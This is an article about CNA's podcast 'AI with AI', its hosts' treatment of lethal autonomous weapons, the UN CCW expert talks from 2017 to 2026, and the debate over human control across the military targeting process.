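# David Broyles and the AI with AI Podcast on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the UN Arms-Control Talks

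## The podcast, its hosts and the weapons debate it covered

*AI with AI* was a podcast about artificial intelligence and its military uses. CNA produced it from the autumn of 2017 until 24 February 2023. CNA is a nonprofit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that does much of its work for the US Navy and Marine Corps. Two of its scientists, Andy Ilachinski and David Broyles, hosted the podcast. The title is short for *Artificial Intelligence with Andy Ilachinski*.

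The hosts kept returning to the argument over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments opened formal expert talks on such weapons in Geneva in November 2017, when the podcast was a few weeks old. The hosts followed those talks from the first session, often with their colleague Larry Lewis, who had served on the US delegation.

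### The terms of the debate

States have no agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapon. The working definition above is based on what happens after activation. A garden sprinkler with a motion sensor works the same way, since its owner decides where to put it and when to switch it on, and it then sprays whatever crosses the lawn. Armed forces already have weapons that work somewhat like this. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, from March 2026, describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can target and hit incoming missiles by algorithm once an operator turns that mode on. It also describes a missile that flies some distance from the aircraft, switches on a seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even though the radar could be on a hospital roof.

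ChinaTalk's speaker classes that missile as semi-autonomous. This is understandable because a pilot has first judged that a legitimate target is present, but the seeker still selects the object the missile hits. Much of the difficulty over definitions comes from cases like this.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons judged excessively injurious or indiscriminate, such as blinding lasers. It adds limits on specific weapons to the general law of war, which still applies. CNA used several names for the treaty in the podcast's show notes, including "Geneva Convention on Conventional Weapons". The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, are a different set of treaties.

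In December 2016 the CCW's member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss LAWS. According to Lawfare, the group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. An army may shell a truck full of ammunition but not a bus carrying civilians. If the truck is outside a full school, the commander has to weigh the children's lives against the military value of destroying the ammunition, and may have to hold fire.

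Many participants in the debate want a further standard, meaningful human control, under which people must keep real, informed influence over the use of force. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has this kind of control only while awake, watching the road and with time to react. States and scholars dispute how much information and time a person needs, and at which stage of an operation.

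### CNA and its sponsor

CNA has a military half, the Center for Naval Analyses, and a civilian half, the Institute for Public Research, which works for agencies in fields such as justice and emergency response. CNA describes the Center as the only federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for the Department of the Navy. An FFRDC is a private body that serves the long-term research needs of a particular government sponsor. The Center began in 1942 as a group of civilian scientists helping the Navy fight German submarines.

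According to a 2021 question-and-answer sheet from CNA, the centre gets a long-term contract and more access to government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor. In return, it may not compete for other federal requests for proposals, must stay out of most commercial work, and cannot make or market products that the government uses. The Defense Department's centres must also be run by nonprofits, to prevent conflicts of interest.

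The military half of CNA gets its contracts from the Pentagon, whose weapons policy the podcast discussed. CNA says that the federal rules call for objectivity and independence, and that its analysts can question current practice in ways that civil servants and military subordinates may find difficult. This is CNA's account of itself, though it is reasonable as far as it goes. CNA's interest is less obvious than that of a company selling drones, but it is not independent of the Pentagon.

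Both hosts belonged to CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI. CNA's *Our Mission* describes the center's mission as supporting the "effective incorporation" of autonomy and AI in military operations. It also lists dangers, including unpredictable behaviour and civilian casualties in some settings. People working under such a mission start by asking how to use the technology well, rather than whether anyone should have it, as a campaigner for a ban would.

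CNA's *AI with AI* page has a disclaimer that the views expressed are those of the commentators and do not necessarily reflect those of CNA or its sponsors. A remark by Broyles is not CNA policy, nor is a CNA report evidence of what he thinks.

### The hosts and their source on Geneva

Before working on autonomy, Broyles earned a doctorate in chemistry from Cornell and did field work with the armed forces. According to his CNA staff biography, *David Broyles*, he analysed electronic warfare in Baghdad and Marine Corps operations in Afghanistan, and advised a Navy fleet commander in Norfolk, Virginia. It lists his specialties as cyber operations and special operations, with a background in improvised explosive devices and naval mine warfare. Mines are among the oldest weapons that go off without anyone choosing the moment. Broyles was a research team leader when the biography was written.

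In August 2022 Broyles, by then a research program director, gave an interview to BMNT, a consultancy, about getting autonomy to work for the Defense Department. CNA's *The Race for Autonomy* summarizes the interview and, unusually, attributes opinions to him by name. He believed that the state of autonomy was "brittle", meaning liable to fail in conditions its designers hadn't planned for. He thought that an "AI winter", a period in which development slows or stops, might be approaching. He also thought people in the Defense Department confused unmanned systems with autonomous ones. A drone that a pilot flies remotely is unmanned but not autonomous, because a person still makes the decisions.

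The AI winter did not come. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Broyles and Ilachinski were discussing it on the show by mid-December. The distinction between unmanned and autonomous systems has held up better. It matters for weapons law because a rule about autonomy would not cover a remotely piloted drone. None of these opinions is a position on a treaty.

Ilachinski is a theoretical physicist who specialises in computer models of complex systems. According to CNA's *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D*, he built two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare, simulations in which a battle emerges from the interactions of many simple combatants, each following its own rules. In the early 1990s he developed a neural-network tool for electronic warfare while working at a naval air station in Washington State. In 2017, the year the podcast began, he published one of the first broad reviews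 of AI, autonomy and swarms in a military setting.

Lewis, who has a doctorate in quantum chemistry, founded the Center for Autonomy and AI and directed it during the show's early seasons. His main field is the protection of civilians. According to CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, he took part in the first analytical work on reducing civilian harm from military operations and wrote the 2016 executive order on civilian casualties as the State Department's senior adviser on the subject. He also served on the US delegation to the UN on lethal autonomous weapons. Listeners therefore heard about the Geneva talks mostly from someone who knew them from inside one national delegation. That experience would have helped with procedure and detail, but his perspective was hardly neutral.

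### Format and run

According to an older version of CNA's *AI with AI* page, the hosts recorded each episode a week before its release and at first published every Friday. By 2022, they released one about every two weeks. An early episode, CNA's *AlphaGo Zero*, covered a program that had taught itself the board game Go in days. The last episode, CNA's *All Good Things*, returned to Go with the news that an amateur had beaten a top program 14 games to one.

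Episodes in between usually covered government and industry news, then research papers, then a book or video, and often had a guest. *Explore every episode of the podcast AI with AI*, from My Podcast Data, reproduces the notes from May 2021 onwards, some with time stamps that show how long the hosts spent on a weapons item. A little over seven minutes into the 17 December 2021 episode, they reached *Slaughterbots 2.0*, a campaign film against autonomous weapons that came out ahead of a GGE session. Five minutes later they had moved on to living robots made from frog cells. In June 2022 they spent about four minutes on the planned revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The interviews with Lewis, however, could fill an episode or two.

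### Episodes on autonomous weapons

The table lists the main episodes. "Both" means Ilachinski and Broyles. Dates marked "about" are estimates based on the episode numbers, because CNA didn't date those pages.

| Date | Episode | Who took part | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov 2017 | 1.5, *Slaughterbots and Fruit Flies* | Both | First GGE meeting |
| 24 Nov 2017 | 1.6, *U.N. Convention on Conventional Weapons* | Both, Lewis | The same meeting, at length |
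| About Feb 2018 | 1.16, *Lethal Autonomy and the Military Targeting Process* | Both, Lewis, Merel Ekelhof | Meaningful human control |
| 20 July 2018 | 1.39, *Terminator or Data?* | Lewis, Shawn Steene | Directive 3000.09 |
| About 24 Aug 2018 | 1.44, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* | Broyles, Lewis | Risks of AI in war |
| About 31 Aug 2018 | 1.45, *Enter the Dragonfly* | Both | August GGE meeting |
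| 14 and 21 Sept 2018 | Two releases with the same notes | Both | Results of that meeting, briefly |
| 28 Sept and 5 Oct 2018 | 1.48, *Keep Talking and No Robot Explodes* | Both, Lewis | The group's draft conclusions |
| About April 2019 | 2.26, *LAWS & DOTAr* | Both, Lewis, Anna Williams | State of the UN talks |
| 28 May 2021 (repeat) | *A.I. in the Sky* | Both, Arthur Holland Michel | Predictability of military AI |
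| 4 June 2021 | *Just the Tip of the Skyborg* | Both | Red Cross call for new rules |
| 11 June 2021 | *Someday My 'Nets Will Code* | Both | Kargu-2 drone in Libya |
| 3 Sept 2021 | *The WHO AI* | Both | First GGE session of 2021 |
| 17 Dec 2021 | *Is it alive or is it Xeno-rex?* | Both | *Slaughterbots 2.0* |
| 3 June 2022 | *Top Gan: Swarmaverick* | Both | Planned revision of Directive 3000.09 |
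| 10 Feb 2023 | *Up, Up, and Autonomy!* | Both, Kristen Fletcher, Marina Lesse | The revised directive |
| 24 Feb 2023 | *All Good Things* | Both | US declaration on military AI |

The first entry may not be a reliable account of the meeting. CNA's *AI with AI* (2017) feed dates it to 17 November, the closing day of the GGE's first session, yet the notes call the meeting "recent". If the hosts were already recording a week ahead, they spoke before the session began. Lewis's appearance a week later is a more reliable guide to what the show reported from the meeting. CNA's *U.N. Convention on Conventional Weapons, Part I* describes that episode as covering the schedule, the discussions and the mood of the participants.

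Broyles and Ilachinski, the regular hosts, were both away for episode 1.39, and Lewis hosted in their place. According to CNA's *Terminator or Data?*, his guest was Shawn Steene of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, who managed Directive 3000.09 and sat on the US delegation in Geneva. The views expressed in that episode therefore can't be attributed to either regular host.

In episode 1.44, by contrast, Broyles was the only regular host. He and Lewis discussed four common objections: that AI will destroy the world, that lethal autonomy is unethical, that nobody would be accountable, and that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. They then turned to practical risks in operations, training, testing and law. The episode is the most likely place to find Broyles's own thinking on the subject at any length, but the notes in CNA's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* describe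 the discussion without attributing any argument to either man.

The show notes record which subjects came up, when and with whom, but seldom what a host thought of them. The Red Cross's call for new rules gets one sentence, which doesn't show whether Broyles welcomed the idea or thought it hopeless. The entry on the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that UN investigators linked to an attack in Libya, puts "fully autonomous" in quotation marks and notes that it is unclear whether anyone died. Either host, or neither, may have shared that caution. A rare exception is the entry for 3 June 2022, in which "Dave wonders" about the words "unmanned" and "autonomous" as applied to a Chinese drone carrier. Broyles's question is consistent with what he told BMNT two months later.

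In 2021 the hosts were interviewed for an hour on another podcast, *AI Today*, and their own show rebroadcast the conversation on 24 September. CNA's *AI Today* page has a summary but no transcript. The summary lists AI trends, obstacles to military adoption and surprises from four years of broadcasting, but doesn't mention Geneva or a weapons ban.

An account of how the show treated autonomous weapons therefore rests on the show notes and the guests' own publications, two of which matter most. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that any analysis of meaningful human control should centre on how armed forces actually choose and strike targets, a theme she discussed on episode 1.16 while a doctoral candidate in Amsterdam. Lewis's CNA report, *AI and Autonomy in War*, covers the same subject as episode 1.44. He finds that the common fears either go beyond what the technology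 can do or overlook how militaries use weapons, though he does not call them spurious. Broyles discussed these subjects with both guests, but the notes do not record whether he agreed with them.

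## The UN expert meetings from 2017 to 2026

The Geneva talks are the easiest part of the podcast's coverage to check, because in most years the UN published what the GGE agreed. CNA's show notes on these meetings are usually a sentence or two long. They are mostly accurate about the agenda but omit almost all of the states' positions.

### How the group works

Any of the 128 states that have joined the CCW may send a delegation. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, 80 to 100 governments usually do, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and every NATO member. Other states may observe. The Red Cross, campaigners and academics join the discussion, but only states make decisions. CNA also attended, and the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists a "CAN Center for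 Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" among the participants, evidently a misprint for Lewis's center.

The CCW's members give the group a mandate, a short text that sets out what it may work on and for how long. A mandate to discuss a subject doesn't allow the group to negotiate a treaty on it, so much of the dispute in Geneva has been over which verbs the mandate uses. Before 2024, according to Just Security, members mostly renewed the mandate a year at a time. Each year the group had two one-week sessions to agree on a report. It dropped whatever members hadn't agreed on by the last night and largely started again the next year.

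Because the group works by consensus, a government can block a passage it dislikes without persuading anyone else, so the agreed text tends to include only what every government will accept. Late on the final night, the chair has to decide which passages to keep and which to drop, since one refusal could leave the group with no report.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol to the CCW, a framework agreement whose five existing protocols each cover a particular kind of weapon. Under Article 8(2), a majority of members, if it includes at least 18, can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. According to Just Security, such a majority probably exists already. But as long as members also insist on consensus at the conference, one state could still block the protocol.

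Treaty supporters could instead go to the UN General Assembly or set up their own process, where a majority could adopt a text. The military powers might then stay away, and the treaty would bind mainly the states least likely to build the weapons.

### November 2017: a "mandate to discuss"

The CCW's members had given the new group ten days of meetings in 2017. According to the United Nations (2017), they planned a first session for April or August and a second for November. The first session never took place, leaving only the five days in November.

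The show first mentioned the meeting in CNA's *Slaughterbots and Fruit Flies*, which describes it as laying the groundwork for a discussion. For Lewis's appearance a week later, CNA correctly wrote that the states had met with a "mandate to discuss" autonomous weapons, which was a useful warning to any listener who expected a treaty.

The notes leave out what the group agreed. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the main conclusions were that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for any new weapon they deploy in armed conflict. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* adds that the group's work should not hold back civilian research and that the interaction between people and machines needed more study.

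The first conclusion mattered, obvious as it sounds, because governments on both sides of the treaty debate could build on it. Those that oppose a treaty can argue that the law already covers these weapons and nothing more is needed. Governments that want one can agree that the law applies, but reply that the general law does not settle how much a machine may decide.

Lewis also discussed the group's next steps, which the CCW's members decided at their annual meeting from 22 to 24 November. They gave the group ten days of meetings in 2018 and kept Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. The episode came out on the last day of the annual meeting, but episodes were usually recorded a week before release, so Lewis was probably describing what he expected the members to decide.

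### The 2018 draft and its six headings

The group met for a week in April 2018 and another in August. The second week overran by eight hours and ended at 1:10 a.m. on Saturday 1 September. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists three drafts of the conclusions from the preceding days and the text of 1 September, titled "Emerging commonalities, conclusions, and recommendations".

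Lewis went through the draft over two episodes, on 28 September and 5 October, weeks before the UN issued the official report on 23 October. According to CNA's *Keep Talking and No Robot Explodes, Part I*, he also discussed the participants' different viewpoints. The notes list the draft's six topics but describe only one, the recommendation of ten days of talks in 2019. The official report has the same six parts.

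The ten possible guiding principles begin with the 2017 conclusion on humanitarian law. Under the principles, people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring it, and build risk assessment into its design and testing. Two other principles are that the technology should not be anthropomorphized and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

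*Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) describes how these principles came about. Acheson wrote for Reaching Critical Will and wanted a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it includes details missing from the official report. Few delegations seem to have expected to negotiate principles, and they began to realise only on the Friday that they were doing so. The United States and a few others wanted the group to explore the "benefits" of autonomous weapons. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept that word in the principles. The final text asks states to consider using the technology "in upholding compliance" with the law, which looks like the American idea without the word "benefits".

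The United States and Russia also argued that human rights law does not necessarily apply to these weapons, while Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to both ethics and human rights. The sentence introducing the principles mentions ethics but not human rights.

*Characterization* is the UN's cautious word for describing a weapon without defining it. Delegations disagreed about whether the group needed a working definition to make progress. They agreed that technical features alone may not be enough, because autonomy is a matter of degree and a weapon can be highly autonomous in some functions and not at all in others.

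The chair's summary, which the United Nations attached to the report, shows how far apart the delegations were. It lists nine suggested descriptions of the weapons. One covers a system with no human control after activation and no place in the chain of command. Hardly any general would want such a system, so a ban on it would barely restrict militaries. Another covers any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which could include weapons that navies have used for decades. Delegations even disagreed over whether the weapons under discussion already existed. According to the notes, characterization was meant "to promote a common understanding", but the group had not reached one.

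Delegations discussed the human element using a diagram that the chair called the "sunrise slide". It marks the points at which people can influence a weapon, from political direction before development to assessment after use. Delegations agreed that humans must remain accountable at all times. The text is much weaker on whether a person should be able to step in while the weapon is operating. Its wording is only that responsibility "could extend" to this where possible or feasible. The group's hardest question became how much control this leaves people.

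*Military applications.* This part of the report mostly thanks experts for their contributions. *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (Surber, 2018) describes the panel that opened the August session. Knut Dörmann of the Red Cross argued that a machine which starts an attack by itself makes the place, time and nature of the attack uncertain, creating a significant risk that it will break the law. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela of West Point argued that autonomy helps armed forces cope with uncertainty, since a machine may decide faster and more accurately than a person. Both could be right about the same weapon, since it could help a commander deal with an uncertain battlefield even if the commander could not predict exactly what it would do.

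Surber, an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation who attended the talks, thought the two sides were delivering monologues. She also complained that they did not separate land, air and underwater weapons, or narrow AI from general AI. She referred readers to Lewis's *AI and Autonomy in War* on the last point.

The official report sets out four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, more work on how existing law applies, and no further legal measures. It does not name the states behind each option, but Surber does. She lists 26 that insisted on a binding instrument, including Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Pakistan, Peru and China, though China wanted it only for "fully" autonomous weapons. France, Germany and Switzerland preferred a political declaration, so there was no single European position. Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States wanted more discussion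 before accepting any new restraint. Russia held to its own definition of the weapons, which made general agreement harder.

Acheson writes that the "vast majority" of states wanted to start treaty negotiations in 2019. Surber's count of 26 is less than a third of the 82 or more countries present. Much of the difference probably comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, which called for a binding instrument as a group. Counting its statement as the position of every member gives a much larger total than counting it once, and campaigners have reason to choose the larger number.

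The group recommended ten days of meetings in 2019, which CNA's notes announce with "SPOILER ALERT". The more important result was that the group's mandate stayed the same. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but Acheson reports that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States blocked anything beyond further discussion. CNA's notes don't mention that these five states blocked negotiations.

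The official report records a suggestion for "rationalizing the number of days" without saying who made it. When the CCW's members met that November, they cut the talks from ten days to seven for 2019 at Russia's insistence, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Stop Killer Robots (2018), the campaign for a ban, adds that Russia was the only state to insist on the cut and that none of the 88 states present objected to continuing the talks.

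### From the 2019 principles to the failure of 2021

Lewis returned in the spring of 2019 with Anna Williams. The entry in CNA's *LAWS & DOTAr* is a single sentence that mentions the latest developments in the global discussion without identifying any.

The episode came out before the year's main result. In August the group kept the ten principles of 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*, that interaction should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. Diplomats still cite these eleven guiding principles, but they create no new obligations, and the states again failed to agree on which of the four options to pursue.

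For 2020 and 2021, the members gave the group the harder task of clarifying and developing a "normative and operational framework" for the technology. The phrase was vague enough for both supporters and opponents of a treaty to accept.

According to the show notes for 3 September 2021 in *Explore every episode of the podcast AI with AI*, the group had held its first session of the year and its agenda "has moved on" to promoting a common understanding and definition of the weapons. That wording is misleading, because the states were still discussing the same question after three years. Promoting a common understanding was already the first substantive item on the 2018 agenda, and Lewis had covered it on the show.

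The group finished its work that year without an agreed report. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* quotes the chair's admission that "it was not possible" to produce one for the Sixth Review Conference, one of the meetings held about every five years to review the whole treaty. The chair instead issued a personal summary, which doesn't commit any government.

The conference ran from 13 to 17 December 2021, and CNA released the episode that covered *Slaughterbots 2.0* on the last day. The notes in CNA's *Is it Alive or is it Xeno-rex?* mention neither the conference nor the group's difficulties, though Broyles and Ilachinski recorded ahead and could hardly have reported how the conference ended.

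The conference kept the talks going, and the group met again in March and July 2022, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The show notes from March to early September mention neither session. In those months, CNA's Russia and China specialists came on the podcast several times to discuss the war in Ukraine, including the drones both armies were using. A show about military technology had good reason to cover the war rather than another round of talks in Geneva, but its listeners stopped hearing about the talks on the show well before the podcast ended.

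### The rolling text, 2024 to 2026

In late 2023 the CCW's members tried to stop the yearly restart by giving the group a mandate until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, so the states could draft rules without first agreeing whether the rules would bind them. The Dutch chair kept a single "rolling text" from session to session.

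The text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. This is close to the broader of the two 2018 descriptions. The text also calls for human judgment and control, but it does not require "meaningful human control", which most states want. The United States opposes that phrase as a legal standard, arguing that it means different things to different governments.

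States continued to use procedure to obstruct the talks. At one of the members' annual meetings, Russia objected to the presence of observers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that the delegates then held the whole meeting informally and negotiated the final document behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will also followed the 2025 meeting, which lasted 31 minutes.

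Support for moving to negotiations grew all the same. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belong to the CCW and make up a majority of its members. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, also counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general. That figure includes every state that has expressed support since the count began, including states outside the CCW.

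By their count, support for a treaty is weaker among the countries that speak most in Geneva. Of the 26 most active in the formal discussions of March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Decisions require consensus, so any of those eight could block a treaty even with the 130 in favour.

The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down. The 76 states had endorsed versions of the text from before that last week of bargaining, so they may not support the version the group adopted.

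### The Seventh Review Conference

The group's mandate was about to end, so the Review Conference of November 2026 had to decide what came next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported such an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

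Løvold, who wants binding rules, followed the drafting almost hour by hour, and his account shows how seeking consensus weakens a text. Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference on Monday, but a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed passages. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it was reduced to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

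At about two in the morning, the text still provided for the states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

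The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told AFP that the work should determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it merely regulates, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, though it had a stake in saying so because its own diplomat presided. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, pairs the ministry's statement with a news report in which campaigners call the result the lowest common denominator. According to the same report, the United States was among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a ban.

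The ministry has a point if the new mandate is compared with the one from 2018. The group was then allowed to explore options, in 2023 it was allowed to formulate elements, and now it is to produce an instrument. Løvold is right that the new mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be binding, which is the issue that matters most to both camps. At the end of the two years, either Russia or the United States can still refuse a protocol, as they could when Lewis first described the talks on the show.

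## Human control across the targeting process

The GGE's hardest question is how much control people should keep over a weapon that picks its own targets. This question was already being debated before the group was formed. Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only, such as a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon will hit. Article 36 later said that the technology should be predictable and reliable, and that its users should have accurate information about the weapon and the place where they are sending it. It also said that people must be able to judge and intervene in time, and that someone must be accountable for the result.

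Ekelhof and Lewis discussed the idea on the podcast in early 2018. CNA's *Lethal Autonomy and the Military Targeting Process, Part I* describes a two-part discussion of what such control means in military targeting, and says that autonomy is not simply an issue "at the boom", the moment when the weapon goes off. The notes don't attribute that remark to anyone, but it fits what both guests were writing at the time. By the time somebody fires, other people, often with the help of software, have already decided what the operation is for, what counts as a target and which weapon to use.

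### From the objective to the strike

US joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases. Staffs often work on several at once, return to earlier ones when new information arrives, and rush through them when a target appears unexpectedly. A hypothetical attack illustrates each phase.

Suppose an enemy radar outside a town is guiding missiles at passing aircraft. The attacking force has a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives when it picks up a radar signal it recognises. In this example, nobody can call it back after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, a weapon of this kind, could already find and destroy radars in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026.

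The commander first sets the objective and its limits, in this case to keep a flight corridor open for three nights with no attacks inside the town. Planning software can compare options, but people choose the objective. A careless objective causes problems later, because an order to destroy every radar in the province, for example, would include some that threaten no aircraft.

Analysts then develop the target, which means working out what it is and whether attacking it would be lawful and useful. They compare the radar's signal with satellite pictures and check the site against a list of places the force may not strike. A senior officer approves the result. Much of this work is sorting, so software can match signals, flag vehicles in images and rank candidates. Mistakes are also easiest to miss at this stage. If a database still lists a clinic as the warehouse it used to be, everyone at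 later stages starts with the wrong information. An analyst who has hundreds of machine suggestions to review may not examine any of them closely.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists compare ways of dealing with the target, such as jamming the radar, bombing it from an aircraft or sending the munition. Software estimates the blast and the likely harm to civilians. Planners can count the buildings around the spot where a bomb is aimed. But the munition could strike anywhere in its search area, so an accurate estimate has to cover that whole area for as long as the munition is flying.

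The commander then weighs the expected civilian harm against the military gain, decides, and assigns a unit. A program can propose which weapon to use against which target, but a commander who approves fifty such pairings in an hour has probably weighed the harm against the gain for very few of them.

The unit plans and carries out the mission. Its crew draws a ten-by-ten-kilometre box on the map, sets a 90-minute limit and loads the radar's signal. The latest intelligence shows open farmland around the radar, so the crew launches the munition. Forty minutes later the radar's own crew, expecting an attack, drives it into the yard of a school where families are sheltering. The munition detects the correct signal inside the box and within the time limit, and dives at the radar without any malfunction.

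In the last step, assessment, analysts check whether the attack worked and recommend whether to strike again, perhaps using software that compares images from before and after. A radar that stops transmitting may have been destroyed or just switched off. Unless another aircraft was watching, the analysts may never learn about the families, and the next crew will draw its box on the same assumptions.

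Before launch, people chose the attack's aim, the kind of target, the weapon, the area, the time limit and the risk they would accept. After launch, nobody could choose between this radar and another one with the same signal, wait for it to leave the school, or call off the attack. A video link to an operator with an abort button would let the operator wait or stop the attack, provided the enemy didn't jam the link and the operator had time to understand the picture.

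### The case for looking at the whole process

Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* criticises the debate for concentrating on the weapon and its operator. In a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that armed forces already distribute control among many people and that diplomats should start from that practice. For example, a pilot might drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates from headquarters. The pilot never sees the target and can't check whether the building is what the analysts believe it is. If this attack is under human control, people on the ground exercised most of that control hours or days earlier.

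This is a good argument that having a human fire the weapon doesn't prove human control, but it doesn't show that distributed control is good enough. Someone could accept all of Ekelhof's description and conclude that nobody exercises enough judgment even in ordinary bombing.

Lewis's CNA report *Redefining Human Control* (2018) draws on cases in which a person made the final decision and still killed civilians or friendly troops, often because the information was wrong. Requiring a person to pull the trigger would not have prevented these deaths. Lewis therefore wanted people involved throughout the wider targeting process, where they can catch errors before anyone is ready to fire.

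He is convincing on human error, and he knew the casualty records better than almost anyone in the debate. But those records mostly cover attacks that went ahead. When a pilot sees a child on the road and holds fire, there are no casualties to investigate, so a study of disasters will tend to underestimate the value of the last human decision.

### Who judges the particular attack?

Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accept that planning matters. What worries them is the school yard.

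The law of armed conflict applies its main precautions to each attack. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that covers international conflicts, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. The attacking side must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. With the munition in the example, the crew cannot cancel the attack, and nobody is watching who could notice a reason to cancel it.

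Richard Moyes of Article 36 warned in 2016 that governments could stretch the word "attack" until a single human decision covered many strikes over a wide area. Everyone in the chain would have done their job without anyone judging whether a particular radar was a lawful target. The ICRC said in 2021 that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. It recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with enough supervision for a person to step in.

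The reply is that the decision to launch is itself the judgment on the particular attack. The commander knew that the munition might hit any matching radar inside the box for 90 minutes and had to be satisfied that this would be lawful. Gunners cannot call back a shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place the gunner picked. The comparison works well for a munition that searches an empty patch of sea for ten minutes, but badly for one that spends 90 minutes near a town.

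Control before launch can therefore be enough, but only where the commander can reliably predict what the weapon will encounter for as long as it operates. Most of the ICRC's limits are meant to make such prediction possible, and staff would apply them during planning, the stage Ekelhof and Lewis wanted people to examine. The main disagreement is over places where the commander can't make this prediction, and where more careful planning can't replace a person able to stop the attack.

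Prediction is harder still when the targets are soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten drones killed at least two combatants after AI had identified the targets. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area chosen for such an attack: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Choosing the area is a form of control, but the law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and the person choosing the area cannot know who in it will surrender.

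### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon uses a different standard, set out in Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed in November 2012. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That first version, with a few amendments from 2017, was still in force in July 2018, when Lewis interviewed Shawn Steene, the official who managed it. In its notes, CNA promises an account of what the directive "actually means" and of misconceptions about military AI that come up in the UN talks, but it doesn't list the misconceptions. CNA also suggests that future AI may be more like Data, the well-meaning android in *Star Trek*, than Skynet, the network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

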